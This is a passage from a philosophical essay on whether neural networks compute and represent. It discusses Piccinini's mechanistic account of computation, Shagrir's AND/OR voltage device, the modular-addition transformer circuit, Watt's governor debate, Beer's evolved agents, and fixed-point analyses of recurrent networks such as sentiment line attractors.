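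Either label can still be wrong. If the unit were responding to the grass behind the dogs, "dog head" would be a bad description for any purpose, because the unit would not track heads. If the unit's activity made no difference to any output, the label would lack the support that Egan requires from how the network uses the unit. An eliminativist would report the same findings without the label. A realist would add that only one of the two labels might be correct, even if both fitted every finding.

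The label would also stop applying if someone gave the network a new task, such as classifying X-rays instead of photographs. The unit would apply the same rule to its inputs, but its activity would no longer correlate with dogs' heads. Egan would then say that the unit had lost its content without any change in what it computes.

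## Definitions of computation that do not require representation

On Egan's account, a unit can stop representing dogs' heads and still compute exactly what it computed before. Jerry Fodor summed up the opposing view in the slogan "no computation without representation". If he is right, anyone who accepts that a neural network computes must also accept that it contains representations, and can reject anti-representationalism about that network without examining its activations.

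### The semantic view of computation

The slogan is partly an attempt to explain why a calculator computes and a rock does not. Suppose a system computes whenever we can pair its physical states with the steps of a computation. A rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses this example to show how easy such pairings are to find. Requiring each state to cause the next would exclude the rock's sequence, because the sun causes the warming, but every physical system would still perform some computation.

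Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn instead held the semantic view of computation, which defines computing as the manipulation of representations. On this view, the rock doesn't compute because its temperatures don't represent anything. The view suits philosophers of mind because thoughts tend to follow one another in ways that make sense given their content, and computation is the only known physical process that handles states in ways that match their meaning, as *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) observes.

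Fodor thought that a computer responds only to the form of its symbols, not to their meanings, and that this form determines which computation it performs. He thought content matters only to whether the machine computes at all. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues that content also helps determine which computation a system performs.

The semantic view of computation is too broad if any manipulation of representations counts. Painting a picture manipulates representations, but hardly anyone would call it computing. Fodor and Pylyshyn required the representations to have a language-like structure, but the mathematical theory of computation has no such requirement, and ordinary computers also process plain strings of letters.

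### The mechanistic account

Gualtiero Piccinini rejects the slogan. Piccinini (2004), in *Computation Without Representation*, appeals to the people who know most about computers, the theorists of computability and the designers of machines, and argues that they don't identify computational states by content. A programmer can make a computer put meaningless strings of letters into alphabetical order. In a short statement of his view, *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), he defines a computing system as a mechanism that has the function of manipulating vehicles according to a rule, where the rule is sensitive only to differences between portions of the vehicles. The terms mean the following:

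- A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose activities together give the whole its capacities.
- A function is what a part or system contributes to the goals of organisms. The heart's function is to pump blood, and a calculator's function comes from what it does for the people who use it.
- A vehicle is a physical variable, such as a voltage, whose values can enter the system, change inside it and leave it. Philosophers of mind use the word for states that carry content, but Piccinini's vehicles need not carry any.
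- A rule links inputs, and possibly the system's internal state, to outputs.

The rule depends only on differences within the vehicles, so the same computation can run on any material with enough distinguishable states. Piccinini calls this medium-independence. Cooking is not medium-independent, because a recipe depends on what the ingredients are made of.

Suppose a machine that sorts letters receives the meaningless string "qzb". Its vehicles are three voltage patterns in a row. Its rule is to compare neighbouring patterns and swap any pair in the wrong order, so it returns "bqz". Engineers built it to do this for people who want sorted lists. This description includes everything the definition requires without referring to what the string means.

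The account also excludes most of what the semantic view excludes. The weather has no function, digestion depends on the chemistry of food, and a random-number generator follows no rule of the required kind. Whether bacteria compute is less clear, and Piccinini leaves that question to biologists.

Functions give the account a standard of error that doesn't depend on content. If a worn part makes the sorter return "bzq", the sorter has miscomputed without misrepresenting anything. Appealing to functions doesn't presuppose content, even though people's goals are about things. A stomach has a function but represents nothing, and a goal that gives a machine its function doesn't make the machine's voltages stand for anything.

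### One gate and two truth tables

The best-known objection to non-semantic accounts starts from a circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. A logical function is AND if its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR if its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
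| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

A logic gate that computes AND when high voltage counts as 1 computes OR when high voltage counts as 0. Mark Sprevak concluded in 2010 that we need at least a minimal content, an assignment of 1 and 0 to the voltages, to say which computation the gate performs. In *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, Miłkowski considers a similar pair of circuits and finds that, at first sight, the case is harder to answer than other objections to the mechanistic account.

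In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) replies by describing the gate's mirror image, which gives a low voltage only when both inputs are low. If we put both gates in one machine, we can tell them apart by their voltages alone, before we assign 1 and 0. The assignment then determines which is the AND gate and which is the OR gate.

This seems right for a gate with two voltage ranges, because swapping 1 and 0 renames the states without changing which states count as the same.

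### Shagrir's device

Shagrir's example is harder to answer because it does change which states count as the same. His device distinguishes three ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. We can map the three ranges onto two digits by grouping medium with either low or high.

| Inputs, in either order | Output | Medium grouped with low, as 0 | Medium grouped with high, as 1 |
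|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is AND and the fourth is OR, although high counts as 1 in both. The ambiguity carries over to larger machines. Shagrir adds a similar gate that gives high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. When both gates receive two high inputs, the first gives high and the second gives medium. If medium counts as 0, the outputs read 10, which is 2 in binary, so the pair of gates has added 1 and 1. If medium counts as 1, the outputs read 11, and the machine is two OR gates side by side.

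Shagrir argues from this device to the semantic view:

1. A physical system can implement several formal structures at once, as this one implements AND and OR.
2. When we classify what the system computes, we may count one of these structures in one setting and another elsewhere.
3. Something must determine which structure counts.
4. At least part of what determines it is the content of the system's states.
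5. So content helps to fix which computation the system performs.

Suppose the device is part of a sensor, where low and medium outputs both mean "apple" and high means "orange". It then computes AND. If we move it to a setting where medium and high both mean "orange", it computes OR. Shagrir holds that a change of content affects the computation only if it changes which states share a content. In the original sensor, the device would still compute AND if low and medium came to mean "green" and high came to mean "red".

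Shagrir accepts that a system implements a formal structure whether or not its states have content, but denies that implementing one is enough for computing. Michael Rescorla pointed to a simple vending machine that takes coins, keeps track of the total and gives out drinks, apparently without representing anything. Shagrir replies that Rescorla has treated implementing and computing as the same thing.

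### Replies to Shagrir

Piccinini accepts that something outside the device determines which computation matters, but he looks for it in the device's wider function. If the output drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, then medium and low outputs have the same effect on the arm. That is enough to identify the computation as AND without saying what the voltages mean.

Shagrir answers that the arm might move a little on medium and a lot on high. The ambiguity would then return, because we would have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving. However, if the arm responds differently to all three outputs, we have no reason to choose between AND and OR. It would be natural to say that the device computes a three-valued function and that the arm uses all three values.

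His other answer is a case where content and wider function conflict. Medium and high both mean "orange", but the arm moves only on high. He says we would cite OR to explain how the device sorts fruit, even though the arm's behaviour points to AND. This requires medium to mean "orange" even though it doesn't move the arm. A theory that derives content from correlation can allow this if medium reliably occurs with oranges. But someone who agrees with Ramsey that content must bear on what a state does will ask what makes "orange" the content of medium. The case is therefore persuasive only on some theories of content.

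Shagrir also considers whether wider function and content always match. He argues that describing a system's wider function would then just be explaining its content in other terms, and the semantic view would be right. But wider function also applies to the letter sorter, whose strings have no content to explain. Shagrir concedes that his argument about the device doesn't directly cover systems without content, and he relies on a separate argument that computing systems always have content.

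Dewhurst rejects the demand to choose between AND and OR. For him, the voltage table is the full description of the computation, and the device has three kinds of digit. A drawback is that a device with three voltage ranges and one with two never perform the same computation, even when people use both to add. Dewhurst says that they run the same algorithm but differ in computational structure. He admits that his view, taken to its extreme, implies that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests either letting experts decide which physical differences matter or accepting this result. He later remarks that the relevant properties are those the processing parts can detect. This seems a better answer, because a difference in colour between two wires would then not affect what they compute.

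Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version keeps the three classes of state but drops the particular voltages, so a hydraulic device with the same table would count as equivalent. His version still distinguishes three-range devices from two-range ones. Shagrir objects with the example of a factory that makes sensors to carry out a single function. If we found that some of the sensors also implemented a second function that nobody used, we would still regard them all as computing the same thing. This is a good objection to making the full table the only basis for comparison, but it doesn't favour content over use, because an account based on either would ignore the unused function.

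Egan identifies a computation by the mathematical function computed. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she argues that the external facts that determine whether a system computes AND or OR are causal facts about how voltages at the sensors affect behaviour, not facts about representation.

Shagrir does show that a device considered in isolation may not determine a single useful description of what it computes. A researcher who studies one part of a neural network faces the same problem, because the part may distinguish more states than later layers use.

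### Whether neural networks compute

Piccinini changed his view on whether neural networks compute when he changed his definition of computation. *Connectionist Computation* (2007) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that typical connectionist systems compute, that computing requires executing a program, and that connectionist systems don't execute programs. Piccinini gave up the second claim, so a trained network can compute even though it has no list of instructions to look up.

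In 2008, Piccinini defined computation as producing strings of digits from other strings of digits, where each digit belongs to one of finitely many types. In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, he concluded that many networks compute in this sense, including ordinary digital computers, which are very large networks of logic gates. He thought that brains might well be among the networks that don't. His 2015 book, *Physical Computation*, widened the definition to cover continuous variables. Shagrir reports that all neural networks compute under the newer definition, though some of their computations are not digital.

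The wider definition applies even to a single hidden unit. The vehicles are the unit's input and output values, and the rule is to take the weighted sum of the inputs and replace it with zero if it is negative. The rule depends only on the values and which connection each arrives on, so the same unit could run on a different chip or be worked out on paper. Engineers and users supply the function. A network trained to assign random labels to images of random noise would also meet the definition, even though the noise contains nothing for its hidden units to represent.

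*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* describes language models as encoding information on continuous scales and processing it with nondigital operations, such as matrix multiplication. This is true of the mathematics, but the computers that run these models store each activation in a fixed number of bits, and a 16-bit activation can take at most 65,536 values. The machine running a language model therefore performs digital computation even by Piccinini's older definition. The wider definition is needed to count brains, analog hardware, and the network itself, considered apart from the machine, as computing.

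The standard of error is less helpful for trained networks than for the letter sorter. If a chip fails and produces a wrong activation, the network has miscomputed. But if a network labels a mop as a dog while its hardware is working properly, it has followed its rule and failed only by the standard of its users' goals.

Interpretability researchers often build representation into their notion of computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks perform computations over representations. In terms of David Marr's levels of analysis, it places multiplication by the weights at the level of implementation, below the algorithm. It counts an activation pattern as a representation if the pattern meets criteria of information, use and misrepresentation. On Piccinini's definition, multiplying by the weights is already a computation,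 so saying that a pattern meets the three criteria is an additional claim, which researchers have to support separately for each pattern.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, one that identifies what would have changed the result. It notes that Piccinini rejects this view. This disagreement matters little here, because facts about what would have changed the result don't presuppose representational content either.

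### A circuit that adds around a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine is two because the count starts again at twelve. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to add numbers modulo 113. The network receives a and b, each one of 113 possible tokens, and has to produce the token for their sum.

The network turns each token into the sine and cosine of an angle, as if it were placing the tokens around a circle. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so nine is at 270 and five is 150 further on. That makes 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60, or two o'clock. For 113 positions, let θ be 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the tokens wrap around the circle. The network combines the two angles by multiplying and adding:

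cos θ(a + b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos θ(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With k = 1, the answers on either side would score 0.998, almost as high, so the network uses several values of k and adds up the scores. The correct answer scores 1 for every value of k, while wrong answers score noticeably lower for some of them.

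We can describe this procedure without saying what any state stands for. Each token produces certain activations, the network multiplies and adds them, and the highest score determines the output. The tokens could be 113 meaningless shapes. So the circuit performs a computation in Piccinini's sense, a particular operation on 113 tokens, before anyone interprets it.

Calling the operation "addition of numbers" also assigns numbers to the tokens, and more than one assignment fits. If we double every token's number, starting again from zero at 113, the network still adds correctly, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Any multiplier from 1 to 112 also works, so there are 112 ways to number the tokens. We could also treat the tokens as turns of a wheel with 113 positions, and the output as the two turns combined. None of these choices changes the network's activations or the operation it performs. This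 makes the circuit more like the gate with two voltages than like Shagrir's device.

Shagrir's problem would arise if something downstream grouped the network's answers. Suppose an app showed one message for answers up to 56 and another for the rest. The app and network together would compute a coarser function than the network does, and we could identify that function from the app's behaviour alone. Choosing an algorithm is a separate difficulty, since many algorithms can fit a single network if nothing restricts how we map them onto it.

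The small transformer's tokens are used only in the addition table, whereas a language model's numerals also appear in prices, dates and recipes, so there is better reason to say that the numerals stand for numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work on pre-trained language models that also add with Fourier features, which are built from sines and cosines like these. If the same internal states helped a model with both sums and dates, one could argue from those wider uses, though not from the trigonometry, that the states stand for quantities.

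The mechanistic account threatens one of the two notions of representation that Ramsey accepts. On that notion, a component of a computation represents a number when it passes on a value standing for that number. But if a rule over voltages or activations fully describes what the component does, the number may belong only to our explanation of why people find the device useful. Ramsey could reply that we can't explain how the device adds without referring to numbers. This is a good reply for a calculator, which people use to add, but not for every hidden unit that passes a value to the next layer.

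But the account doesn't show that networks lack representations. In the modular-addition circuit, positions on a circle match the structure of the sums, and the network relies on that match to compute them correctly. A defender of map-like representation would look for this kind of evidence. Piccinini says that most computations manipulate representations, and in a 2018 article with Eric Thomson, he argued that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the nervous system. This is consistent with his account, which claims only that computing states don't need content in order to compute.

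## Dynamical analyses of evolved agents and recurrent networks

Piccinini's account describes a trained network as computing, but without appealing to content. Dynamicists often appeal to neither computation nor content. They describe a brain or network as a set of quantities that change together over time, and explain behaviour with the kind of equations physicists use for planets and pendulums.

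The state of such a system is the values of all its quantities at one moment. Its state space contains every state it could be in, with one dimension for each quantity. A pendulum's state space has two dimensions, its angle and how fast that angle is changing. As the pendulum swings, its state follows a path through this space, called a trajectory. A fixed point is a state that the system stays in unless something disturbs it. A pendulum has two, hanging straight down and balancing upright. Only hanging down is an attractor, because friction brings a disturbed pendulum back to it, whereas the slightest push topples an upright one.

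An attractor's basin is the set of all states from which the system ends up at that attractor. When something outside the system changes, such as the input to a network, attractors can move, appear or vanish. A change in the number of attractors is one kind of bifurcation. Two systems are coupled if the state of each affects how the other changes, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase.

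The philosopher Tim van Gelder counts a system as dynamical to the extent that distances between its states matter to its behaviour. In a digital computer, two symbols are either the same or different, and the distance between them doesn't matter. Trained networks fit van Gelder's definition well, since a small change in an activation usually has a small effect on what follows. The definition allows for representations. Van Gelder and Robert Port accepted that attractors, trajectories and even parameter settings could be representations, provided that the rules for how the system changes applied to numbers rather than to representations. But van Gelder's best-known example, from 1995, is a machine that he thinks has no representations.

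### The steam-engine governor

James Watt needed to keep the flywheel of a steam engine turning at a constant speed, although the load on the engine and the heat of the fire varied. He adapted a windmill device now called the centrifugal governor. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing, and as they rise, a linkage narrows the valve that lets in steam. If the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

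Van Gelder contrasts this device with an imagined computational governor. It would measure the speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the correction, adjust the valve and start again. Watt's governor has no such steps. An equation describes how its arms move:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, and the left-hand side is their angular acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and the gearing constant n converts it into the speed of the spindle. The other constants are the strength of gravity g, the length of the arms l, and the friction in the hinges r. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging up and down.

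The arms stay still when their speed and acceleration are both zero. If they are raised at all, that happens when

cos θ = g / (l n²ω²)

If the arms are half a metre long, they hang at about 44 degrees from vertical when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 74 degrees when it turns 80 times a minute. Below about 42 turns a minute, they hang straight down. The equation treats the spindle speed, ω, as fixed, and van Gelder introduces it by imagining that someone has disconnected the arms from the valve. When the arms are connected, a second equation describes how ω changes with the valve setting, which depends on the arm angle, θ, so the engine and the arms are coupled.

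### Whether the arm angle represents engine speed

Van Gelder denies that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, though he admits the idea is attractive. Bechtel defends the idea in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). Both accept that a representation stands in for something else and lets a system behave appropriately towards that thing, but they disagree about whether the arms do this.

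Van Gelder observes that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, which suggests that the notion isn't useful here. Bechtel replies that an explanation can identify a stand-in without calling it a representation. A valve can't respond directly to the speed of a wheel, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into something a linkage could use. Anyone who didn't understand the governor would need to learn this first.

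Van Gelder also argues that a correlation between arm angle and engine speed wouldn't be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and adds that the valve uses the angle and that Watt designed it to. Van Gelder then questions whether the two even correlate. When the engine speeds up, the arms take time to rise, so until they settle, their angle doesn't match the current speed. Bechtel points out that effects often lag behind their causes, and that theories of representation are supposed to allow for inaccuracy. The lag gives his side a fairly clear example of error. If the spindle has just reached 80 turns a minute while the arms are still near 44 degrees, the valve is open too wide for the engine's speed.

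Van Gelder considers his argument about coupling the deepest. Arm angle and engine speed continually determine each other, and he thinks this relationship is too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel doesn't see why a state can't stand in for something it also affects, and the example of a speedometer supports his view. The dial still represents the car's speed when a driver uses it to stay within the speed limit, even though the reading then affects the speed as well as depending on it.

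Van Gelder adds that the governor's smooth operation can only be divided into steps arbitrarily. But the voltages in a digital computer also change smoothly, and the computer still carries out steps. Smoothness in the equations therefore doesn't determine whether a coarser description is also accurate. Bechtel divides the governor into parts instead of steps. The valve controls the steam that drives the flywheel, the spindle converts the flywheel's speed into an angle, and the linkage converts the angle into a valve opening. Each part works by a different physical principle.

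Bechtel answers van Gelder's arguments well, but his own case relies on conditions that a gun's firing pin also meets. Ramsey discusses the governor in the last chapter of his book, where he considers attempts to defend representationalism against dynamical theories. By Ramsey's standard, the arms are receptors, and the valve uses their angle only in the sense that a cartridge uses the pin. He thinks Bechtel's defence keeps the word "representation" by applying it to a relay. Ramsey finds such relays in many theories that scientists already accept, and he sees those theories, rather than some future dynamical theory, as the main threat to representationalism.

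Tonneau thinks van Gelder and Bechtel most likely disagreed because they had different conceptions of representation. If so, further facts about the governor would not have settled their disagreement, since they already agreed about how the governor works.

In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Anthony Chemero instead granted that the arm angle might count as a representation on a reasonable definition, but he asked what anyone gains by calling it one. The equations already predict everything the governor does, and calling the angle a representation predicts nothing more. If a rusty hinge holds the arms at 44 degrees while the engine races, we could say that the governor is misrepresenting the speed, but an equation that includes the rust also predicts that the valve will stay too far open. The equations leave out Watt's aim of keeping the speed constant, and the valve is "too far" open only relative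 to that aim. Chemero's argument is therefore strong as a claim about prediction but weaker as a claim about everything an explanation might provide, since Bechtel was partly explaining why the arms are there.

The governor argument also concerns a system whose equations fit on a few lines. Isaac thinks that enactivists have given too much weight to intuitions about such simple devices. He suggests comparing cognition with the MONIAC, an analog computer from the 1940s in which coloured water flowed between tanks to model a national economy. The MONIAC is as continuous as the governor, but we can't understand what it was doing without knowing, for example, that the water in a certain tank stood for savings. This shows that dynamics and representation are compatible, but not that brains or networks resemble the MONIAC, since its designer and users decided what the water stood for.

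### Laws without parts

Some dynamical explanations don't mention anything inside the system. People who wag both index fingers slowly can easily move them either in step or in opposition. If they gradually speed up, the opposed pattern becomes unstable and gives way to the in-step one. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model explains this with a single quantity φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

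dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The fingers are in step at φ = 0 and opposed at φ = 180 degrees. The in-step pattern is always stable, but the opposed one is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4, and this ratio falls as people move faster.

Zednik (2011) contests the common assumption that all dynamical explanations bring behaviour under a law, as the one about finger movements does. He argues that others, including one of Randall Beer's models of a simulated agent, describe mechanisms with parts. The difference matters for anti-representationalism because a dynamical explanation can count against representations only if it covers the internal states that were supposed to represent. The law about finger movements doesn't describe what happens in the brain, so it could hold whether or not the brain uses representations to produce them.

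### Beer's evolved agents

Beer's simulated agents allow that kind of explanation, because he can record every quantity inside them. Beer also avoids deciding in advance how an agent should do its task. A program generates many small networks at random, tests them, and copies the more successful ones with slight changes. It repeats this for many generations. Each unit in the network follows the equation

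τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

The state of unit i is yᵢ, and τᵢ sets how quickly it changes. The sum combines the signals from other units, each multiplied by a weight wⱼᵢ. The function σ maps a unit's state plus a constant bⱼ to a value between 0 and 1. Iᵢ is the sensory input. The units' states persist and change gradually even when the input stays the same, unlike those of units in a feedforward network.

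A single unit of this kind can hold a memory. With a self-connection weight of 8, b = −4 and τ = 1, it has attractors near 0.2 and 7.8, with an unstable fixed point at 4 between them. Suppose it starts at the lower attractor. A steady input of 2 removes that attractor (any input above about 1.07 would), so the state climbs. Once the state has passed 4, the input can stop. The lower attractor reappears, but the state is now in the basin of the upper one and moves there. The unit's state then depends on the earlier input, although its weights have not changed.

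In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food. An agent had to open its mouth for edible food and keep it closed for inedible food. Sometimes the pairing of smells with food switched without warning. The simplest successful agents had three units. To find out how one of them worked, the researchers held its input constant and mapped the attractors. They then recorded its state at the end of each smell and each reward or penalty over many trials. The recorded states fell into separate clusters, and the transitions between them formed two cycles, one for each pairing of smells with food. A penalty moved the agent from one cycle to the other.

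This diagram of clusters and links is a finite state machine, one of the simplest abstract computers. The researchers cautioned that it only summarised the circuit's normal operation, but they also wrote that the circuits worked by implementing such machines. These statements can be reconciled. The diagram leaves out most of the dynamics. For example, it doesn't show that the agent rarely settles at an attractor, or that it would respond more slowly to the next smell if it did. But the clusters were already in the data, and the diagram correctly gives the order in which the agent's states pass through them. Analysing a system's dynamics can therefore lead to a computational description and also show where that description stops being accurate.

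Dynamical analysis can also reveal something like a representation. The agent's current cycle depends on which smell has recently meant food, and it determines how the agent responds to the next smell. This state persists when no smell is present, and after the smells' roles are swapped, it stays out of date until a penalty corrects it. Dretske could easily count it as a representation, and Ramsey could call it a switch set by past penalties, both on the basis of the same dynamical facts.

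### Information and dynamics in the same agent

In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams compared two kinds of analysis using an agent with a harder task. The agent first had only to observe a falling object, the cue. A second object, the probe, then fell, and the agent had to catch or avoid it depending on whether it was larger or smaller than the cue. Because the cue was gone by then, the task was at least mildly representation-hungry.

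When the agent moves, its view of the probe changes, and the new view affects how it moves next. We can therefore treat agent and environment as a single system that follows one unchanging law. Beer and Williams also treated them as two coupled systems. At each moment, they held the sensory input fixed and worked out which attractors the network would have if that input continued, a method they called a quasistatic approximation. Van Gelder's equation for the arms likewise holds the engine's speed fixed. Early in the probe's fall, the network had one attractor, and its state moved towards it whatever the size of the cue. Later, a bifurcation produced two attractors. The state then moved towards one in trials where the agent would catch the probe and towards the other in trials where it would avoid it.

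The informational analysis measured how much the state of each unit revealed about the sizes of the objects. The measure, mutual information, is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where X might be the size of the cue and Y the state of one unit. If half the cues are large and half small, and the unit is always high after a large one and low after a small one, the unit carries one bit of information. If its state is the same after both, it carries none. By repeating the measurement at each moment, Beer and Williams could see which units held information about the cue as the trial went on. One unit carried the most information about relative size in the period when the catching and avoiding trajectories were furthest apart.

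A trajectory describes a single trial, whereas mutual information is defined only across many trials, because it depends on how a unit's state would have differed if the cue had been another size. The informational analysis is therefore not a simplified version of the dynamical one. Beer and Williams regard the two as complementary, and their results support this. Mutual information shows that a unit's state varies with the size of the cue, but not that the agent uses this variation. The dynamical analysis shows how a small difference in state puts the agent into one basin or the other. An argument that the agent represents the size of the cue would need both findings, so the dynamical analysis provides part of the evidence for a representation in this case.

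### Finding fixed points in trained networks

Beer could examine his three-unit agents almost by eye, but researchers usually train recurrent networks with hundreds of units. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a method for finding the fixed points of these larger networks. If the input stays constant, the network's state h changes at a rate F(h), and a fixed point is any state where F(h) = 0. They defined

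q(h) = ½ |F(h)|²

which is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state changes slowly. The method starts from states that the network visits during its task and repeatedly adjusts them to make q smaller. This resembles training, except that it adjusts the state and leaves the weights alone. Near each fixed point, a much simpler linear equation closely approximates the network, and this equation reveals the directions in which a small disturbance would shrink or grow. A fixed point where disturbances grow in some directions and shrink in others is called a saddle.

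One of their test tasks was a three-bit memory. The network had three inputs, which occasionally received brief pulses of +1 or −1, and three outputs, each of which had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input. If the outputs were (+1, −1, +1) and a −1 arrived on the first input, they had to change to (−1, −1, +1). The trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube, with saddles between neighbouring corners. A pulse pushed the state past a saddle, and the state then moved to the new corner without further input.

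A researcher who trained probes on this network's activations would correctly find that it encodes three bits. The fixed points also let us make two predictions about how the memory will fail that don't follow from knowing which bits are encoded. A pulse too weak to carry the state past the saddle should leave the memory intact, because the state will slide back. Small amounts of noise should also do no lasting damage, however long the network has to hold the memory.

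### A line that adds up sentiment

Maheswaranathan and co-authors applied this method in 2019 to recurrent networks that read reviews, such as those on Yelp, one word at a time and classified them as positive or negative. They found many fixed or nearly fixed points lying roughly along a line. Such a line attractor pulls the network's state towards the line but hardly moves it along the line. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The state's position on the line at the end of the review determined the classification. The researchers found the same arrangement in several kinds of recurrent network and on several collections of reviews.

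A network with one unit shows why the line works as a memory. Let s be the unit's state, x the score of the current word, and w the unit's recurrent weight:

sₜ = w sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

If w = 1, the state is the running total of the scores. With no further input, it stays at its current value, so every value is a fixed point. If w = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the total, so the only fixed point is zero. A word's contribution halves in about 6.6 steps, and only about 0.5% of it is left after 50 words. If w = 0.99, the contribution takes about 69 steps to halve, so an approximate line attractor can be enough for a trained network, provided that reviews are not too long.

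Suppose a review contains one word that scores +1 and, twenty words later, one that scores −1. With w = 1, the total is zero in either order. With w = 0.9, the earlier word has faded to about 0.12, so the review scores −0.88, and it would score +0.88 if the words were swapped. Someone who knew only that the unit encodes accumulated sentiment could not predict this effect of word order.

### What the position on the line stands for

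One could say that the position on the line stands for the sentiment of the review so far, since the network no longer has the words and has only the position in their place. One could instead say that each word shifts the state by a certain amount and that the sum of these shifts determines the output. This second account does not refer to sentiment, and it predicts every state of the network given the weights and the words.

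Scrambling the line's states would do more harm than scrambling the thermostat's. Suppose someone rearranged the positions on the line, so that "slightly positive" lay between "very negative" and "neutral", and adjusted the final output to match. A word such as "delicious" would have to push the state in different directions from different starting points. One push per word would no longer be enough, so the network would mishandle combinations of words that it had handled correctly. The network therefore depends on the order and spacing of its states, which makes the line more like the map-like representations Ramsey accepts than like a receptor.

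A sceptic can accept this and still object to the word "sentiment". Strictly speaking, the positions match a running total of word scores. A sarcastic review full of praise may have a high total even though the writer hated the restaurant. The position would then misrepresent the writer's opinion if that is what it stands for, but it would be accurate if it stands for the running total. Egan would say that both descriptions fit and that the choice depends on what we want to explain. The dynamics don't help us choose, because every push and position is the same under both.

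However, the word "sentiment" helps with some predictions. Chemero's argument applies directly to someone who has the equations and has measured how far each word pushes the state. But someone who knows only that the line tracks sentiment can guess which way "scrumptious" will push the state before measuring anything, and can make the same guess about a second network with quite different weights. The governor has no comparable shortcut because its equation is simple enough not to need one. Egan could reply that the guess relies on a correlation between words' pushes and their meanings, which belongs to her ecological component and not to the gloss. But a researcher who deleted all mention of sentiment, including that correlation, would lose a useful generalisation.

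Maheswaranathan and co-authors, who discovered the line, use both vocabularies. The summary of their paper describes fixed points and linear dynamics, and also says that the networks converge to "low-dimensional representations". Here "representations" seems to mean little more than patterns of activation that vary along a few directions. Sussillo and others in this field also switch easily between saying that a network settles at an attractor and that it stores a memory. They are not taking sides between van Gelder and Bechtel, and their methods would work equally well if either were right.

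### Motifs shared between tasks

In 2024 Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo studied recurrent networks that had learned many tasks at once. In a typical task, the network received a direction, held it through a delay, and then responded towards it or away from it. Another input specified the task. The researchers found that the networks reused "dynamical motifs", patterns such as attractors, decision boundaries and rotations that each do a particular job. For example, tasks that involved remembering a direction shared one ring attractor, a closed loop of fixed points on which each position corresponds to a direction.

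When the researchers allowed only positive activations, separate clusters of units implemented the motifs. Removing a cluster impaired the tasks that needed its motif and largely spared the others. Networks already trained on some tasks could also learn a new one quickly by reconfiguring existing motifs. A list of encoded variables would show that a network encodes direction in two tasks, but not whether both tasks depend on the same structure and will therefore fail together.

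A ring attractor should also make different errors from the three-bit memory. The network corrects noise that pushes its state off the ring, but not noise that pushes it around the ring. Small errors in the remembered direction should therefore build up over a delay, with the average squared error growing roughly in proportion to the delay's length. In the three-bit memory, the state should return to its corner after each small disturbance until a large one flips a bit. A probe could read the stored information out of either network, even though they lose it in different ways.

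### Transformers as dynamical systems

A standard transformer isn't recurrent in the same way. When it processes a token, activity passes once through its layers, and each layer has its own weights. Researchers can study its dynamics by treating the layers as steps in time, or by examining what happens when the model's output becomes its next input.

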